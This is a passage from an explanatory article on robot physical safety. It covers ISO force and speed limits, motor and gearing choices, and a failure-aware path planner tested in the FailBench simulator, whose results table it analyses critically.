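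Both arms stay within the force limit in normal operation. If a loose encoder makes a joint run away, the powerful arm could reach 1.3 m/s before the robot cuts the power. It would then hit a chest with a calculated force of about 580 newtons, twice the limit. The slower arm would hit with at most about 220 newtons, even if its software never detected the fault.

Gearing down a strong motor is a poor way to get this protection. Doubling the gear ratio halves the top speed, but it also doubles the force with which the arm can squeeze someone and quadruples the effective mass that the motor's rotor adds to the arm. A smaller motor avoids both problems. Even then, the motor and gears limit the arm's speed only while the gears are intact. If they break, gravity can accelerate the arm past 0.63 m/s within about 2 centimetres. A counterweight that balances the arm would prevent this without any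 software.

Only physical limits count towards Class I in ISO 10218. According to *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025), a Class I robot's moving parts weigh at most 10 kilograms, its tool moves at no more than 250 millimetres per second, and its arm can press with no more than 50 newtons. The paper notes that 50 newtons is below the onset of pain everywhere on the body that the Mainz researchers tested.

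But a moving arm can briefly exceed that force because its momentum adds to the motor's push. ISO estimates effective mass as half the moving mass plus the load, so an empty 10-kilogram arm counts as 5 kilograms. A slightly heavier arm is limited to about 0.15 m/s if it might hit someone's face, according to the review's figures. A Class I arm at its top speed of 0.25 m/s could therefore exceed the face limit. Ferraro and colleagues say that installers of Class I robots still have to assess the risks of each application.

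The tool matters as well as the arm. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of Universal Robots asks whether it is acceptable for a weak robot to handle a knife. Where pressure sets the limit, the permitted speed is proportional to the contact area. An edge with a hundredth of the contact area would reduce the permitted speed from 0.63 m/s to about 6 mm/s, too slow for most work. A sheath over the blade, or a rule that keeps people away while the robot cuts, would be more practical.

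### Choosing where an object would fall

A robot can also prepare for a failure it cannot prevent. If Tony carries a hot drink along the far side of the hallway from a person, that person is safer even if the gripper opens without warning. Software chooses the route, but once the cup begins to fall, the protection doesn't depend on any further command working.

Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Gracefully*, turn this idea into a planning objective. Their planner looks for the sequence of robot states x₁, …, x_T with the lowest value of

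Σₜ [V(xₜ, xₜ₋₁) + w Σⱼ Σᵢ P(xₜ, eᵢ, rⱼ | failure) × S(eᵢ, rⱼ)]

V is the cost of moving from one state to the next. Each r is a source of danger, which can be the robot's body, the object it carries, or that object's contents. Each e is something in the surroundings, such as a person or a vase. P is the probability that r harms e if a failure happens at that moment, S is the severity of the harm, and w sets the importance of safety relative to efficient movement.

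Suppose a cup dropped at a given moment would hit a person with probability 0.3 on the near side of the hallway and 0.02 on the far side, and a hit has severity 10. The expected harm from a drop is then 3 on the near side and 0.2 on the far side. The planner will choose a longer route if w times the total reduction in expected harm is greater than the penalty for the extra movement.

The objective doesn't include the probability of failure, which is convenient because designers rarely have good failure rates for a new robot. But a sensible choice of w still depends on how often the robot fails. With the same w, the robot would take the same detours whether its gripper drops one cup in a million or one in ten.

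To estimate P for a dropped object, the researchers draw a box around the object and another around each thing below it. They measure how much the boxes overlap when viewed from above and divide that area by the area of the smaller box. If half of a small carried block is above a larger vase, P is 0.5. This method assumes that objects fall straight down, but an object that leaves the gripper moving horizontally at 0.5 m/s from a height of 30 centimetres lands about 12 centimetres further on, and it may then bounce or roll.

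### Four paths in FailBench

Nguyen and colleagues also built FailBench, a simulator for studying what happens after a robot fails. It uses the physics engine MuJoCo. While the robot is moving, FailBench can disable or loosen a joint, add noise to a sensor, or make a gripper fail. It then records where objects touch and with what force.

Their test covered only dropped objects. A simulated Franka Panda arm picked up a block and placed it on another, following one of four paths past red objects with a severity of 10 and white ones with a severity of 2. The researchers ran each path 60 times with a 25% chance of a drop at a random moment, so they could expect about 15 drops per path. The movement cost measures how far the joints travel, and the total uses w = 1.

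| Path | Movement cost | Predicted harm | Total cost | Observed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 1.914 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 1.710 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 1.722 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 2.194 | 0.27 |

The predictions were correct that path 4 was the safest and path 2 the most harmful, but reversed the order of paths 1 and 3. The sizes of the differences were also wrong. Path 1 had slightly lower predicted harm than path 3, yet its observed harm was eight times as high.

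Predicted and observed harm are on different scales, so only their rankings are comparable. Nguyen and colleagues describe the observed values as averages over all runs. For path 2, an average of 5.6 over 60 runs would total 336, or about 22 for each of 15 drops. A typical drop would have to hit two red objects and a white one, or hit the same object repeatedly. Averaging over 15 drops would explain the numbers more simply. Path 2's value could then represent eight hits on red objects and two on white ones, and those of paths 3 and 4 three and two hits on white objects. If so, the two safest paths differ by one hit, which is too little to show that either is safer than the other.

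With w = 1, a planner would choose path 2, which has the lowest total cost but the most observed harm. Raising w above about 1.2 switches the choice to path 3, which requires only 6% more movement than path 2 and had a fourteenth of the observed harm. Above about 4.7, the choice becomes path 4, which requires 53% more movement than path 2 for little or no further benefit. In this example, a small detour avoided most of the observed harm, but the planner would choose it only with a suitable w.

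The test is promising, but it doesn't show how well the method would work in homes. It used one task on one simulated table, and the researchers set the severities themselves. Their method also assumes the robot has complete information about the objects around it. They suggest that models that interpret images and language could estimate how fragile or dangerous each object is. A robot that failed to detect a sleeping cat would still plan its path without accounting for the harm a dropped pan could do to the cat.

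### The cost in speed, strength and shared space

Protections that don't rely on software often prevent useful work as well as harm. An arm that can exert only 50 newtons of force can lift about 5 kilograms at most. It can bring someone a drink, but lifting an 80-kilogram person out of bed takes nearly 800 newtons. A care robot strong enough to do this is also strong enough to injure the person, so its designers have to rely on brakes, safety-rated controllers and ordinary code.

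If a robot arm can't determine which part of a person it might hit, the review's figures limit it to between 0.10 and 0.15 m/s, so moving a cup one metre takes 7 to 10 seconds. At the average limit for contact with the chest, about 1.5 m/s, the same move would take less than a second. A system that tracks people could let the arm use much of this extra speed, but a false reading could then make it move too fast near someone's face.

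The contact-speed formula doesn't cover a humanoid that topples. A lighter humanoid is safer in a fall, but even a 10-kilogram one releases about 39 joules if its centre of mass drops 40 centimetres.

Fences would solve many of these problems in a factory, but a household robot has to enter the rooms where people live. A family could let a powerful robot work only in a closed kitchen or while everyone is out, but it would lose most of the help the robot could give. It is often easier to put the barrier around the hazard. A locking lid on Tony's cup would keep most of the coffee in if a bearing failed, a wheel slipped or another robot ran into him. Somebody would have to close the lid first, though, and the cup could still fall on someone's foot.
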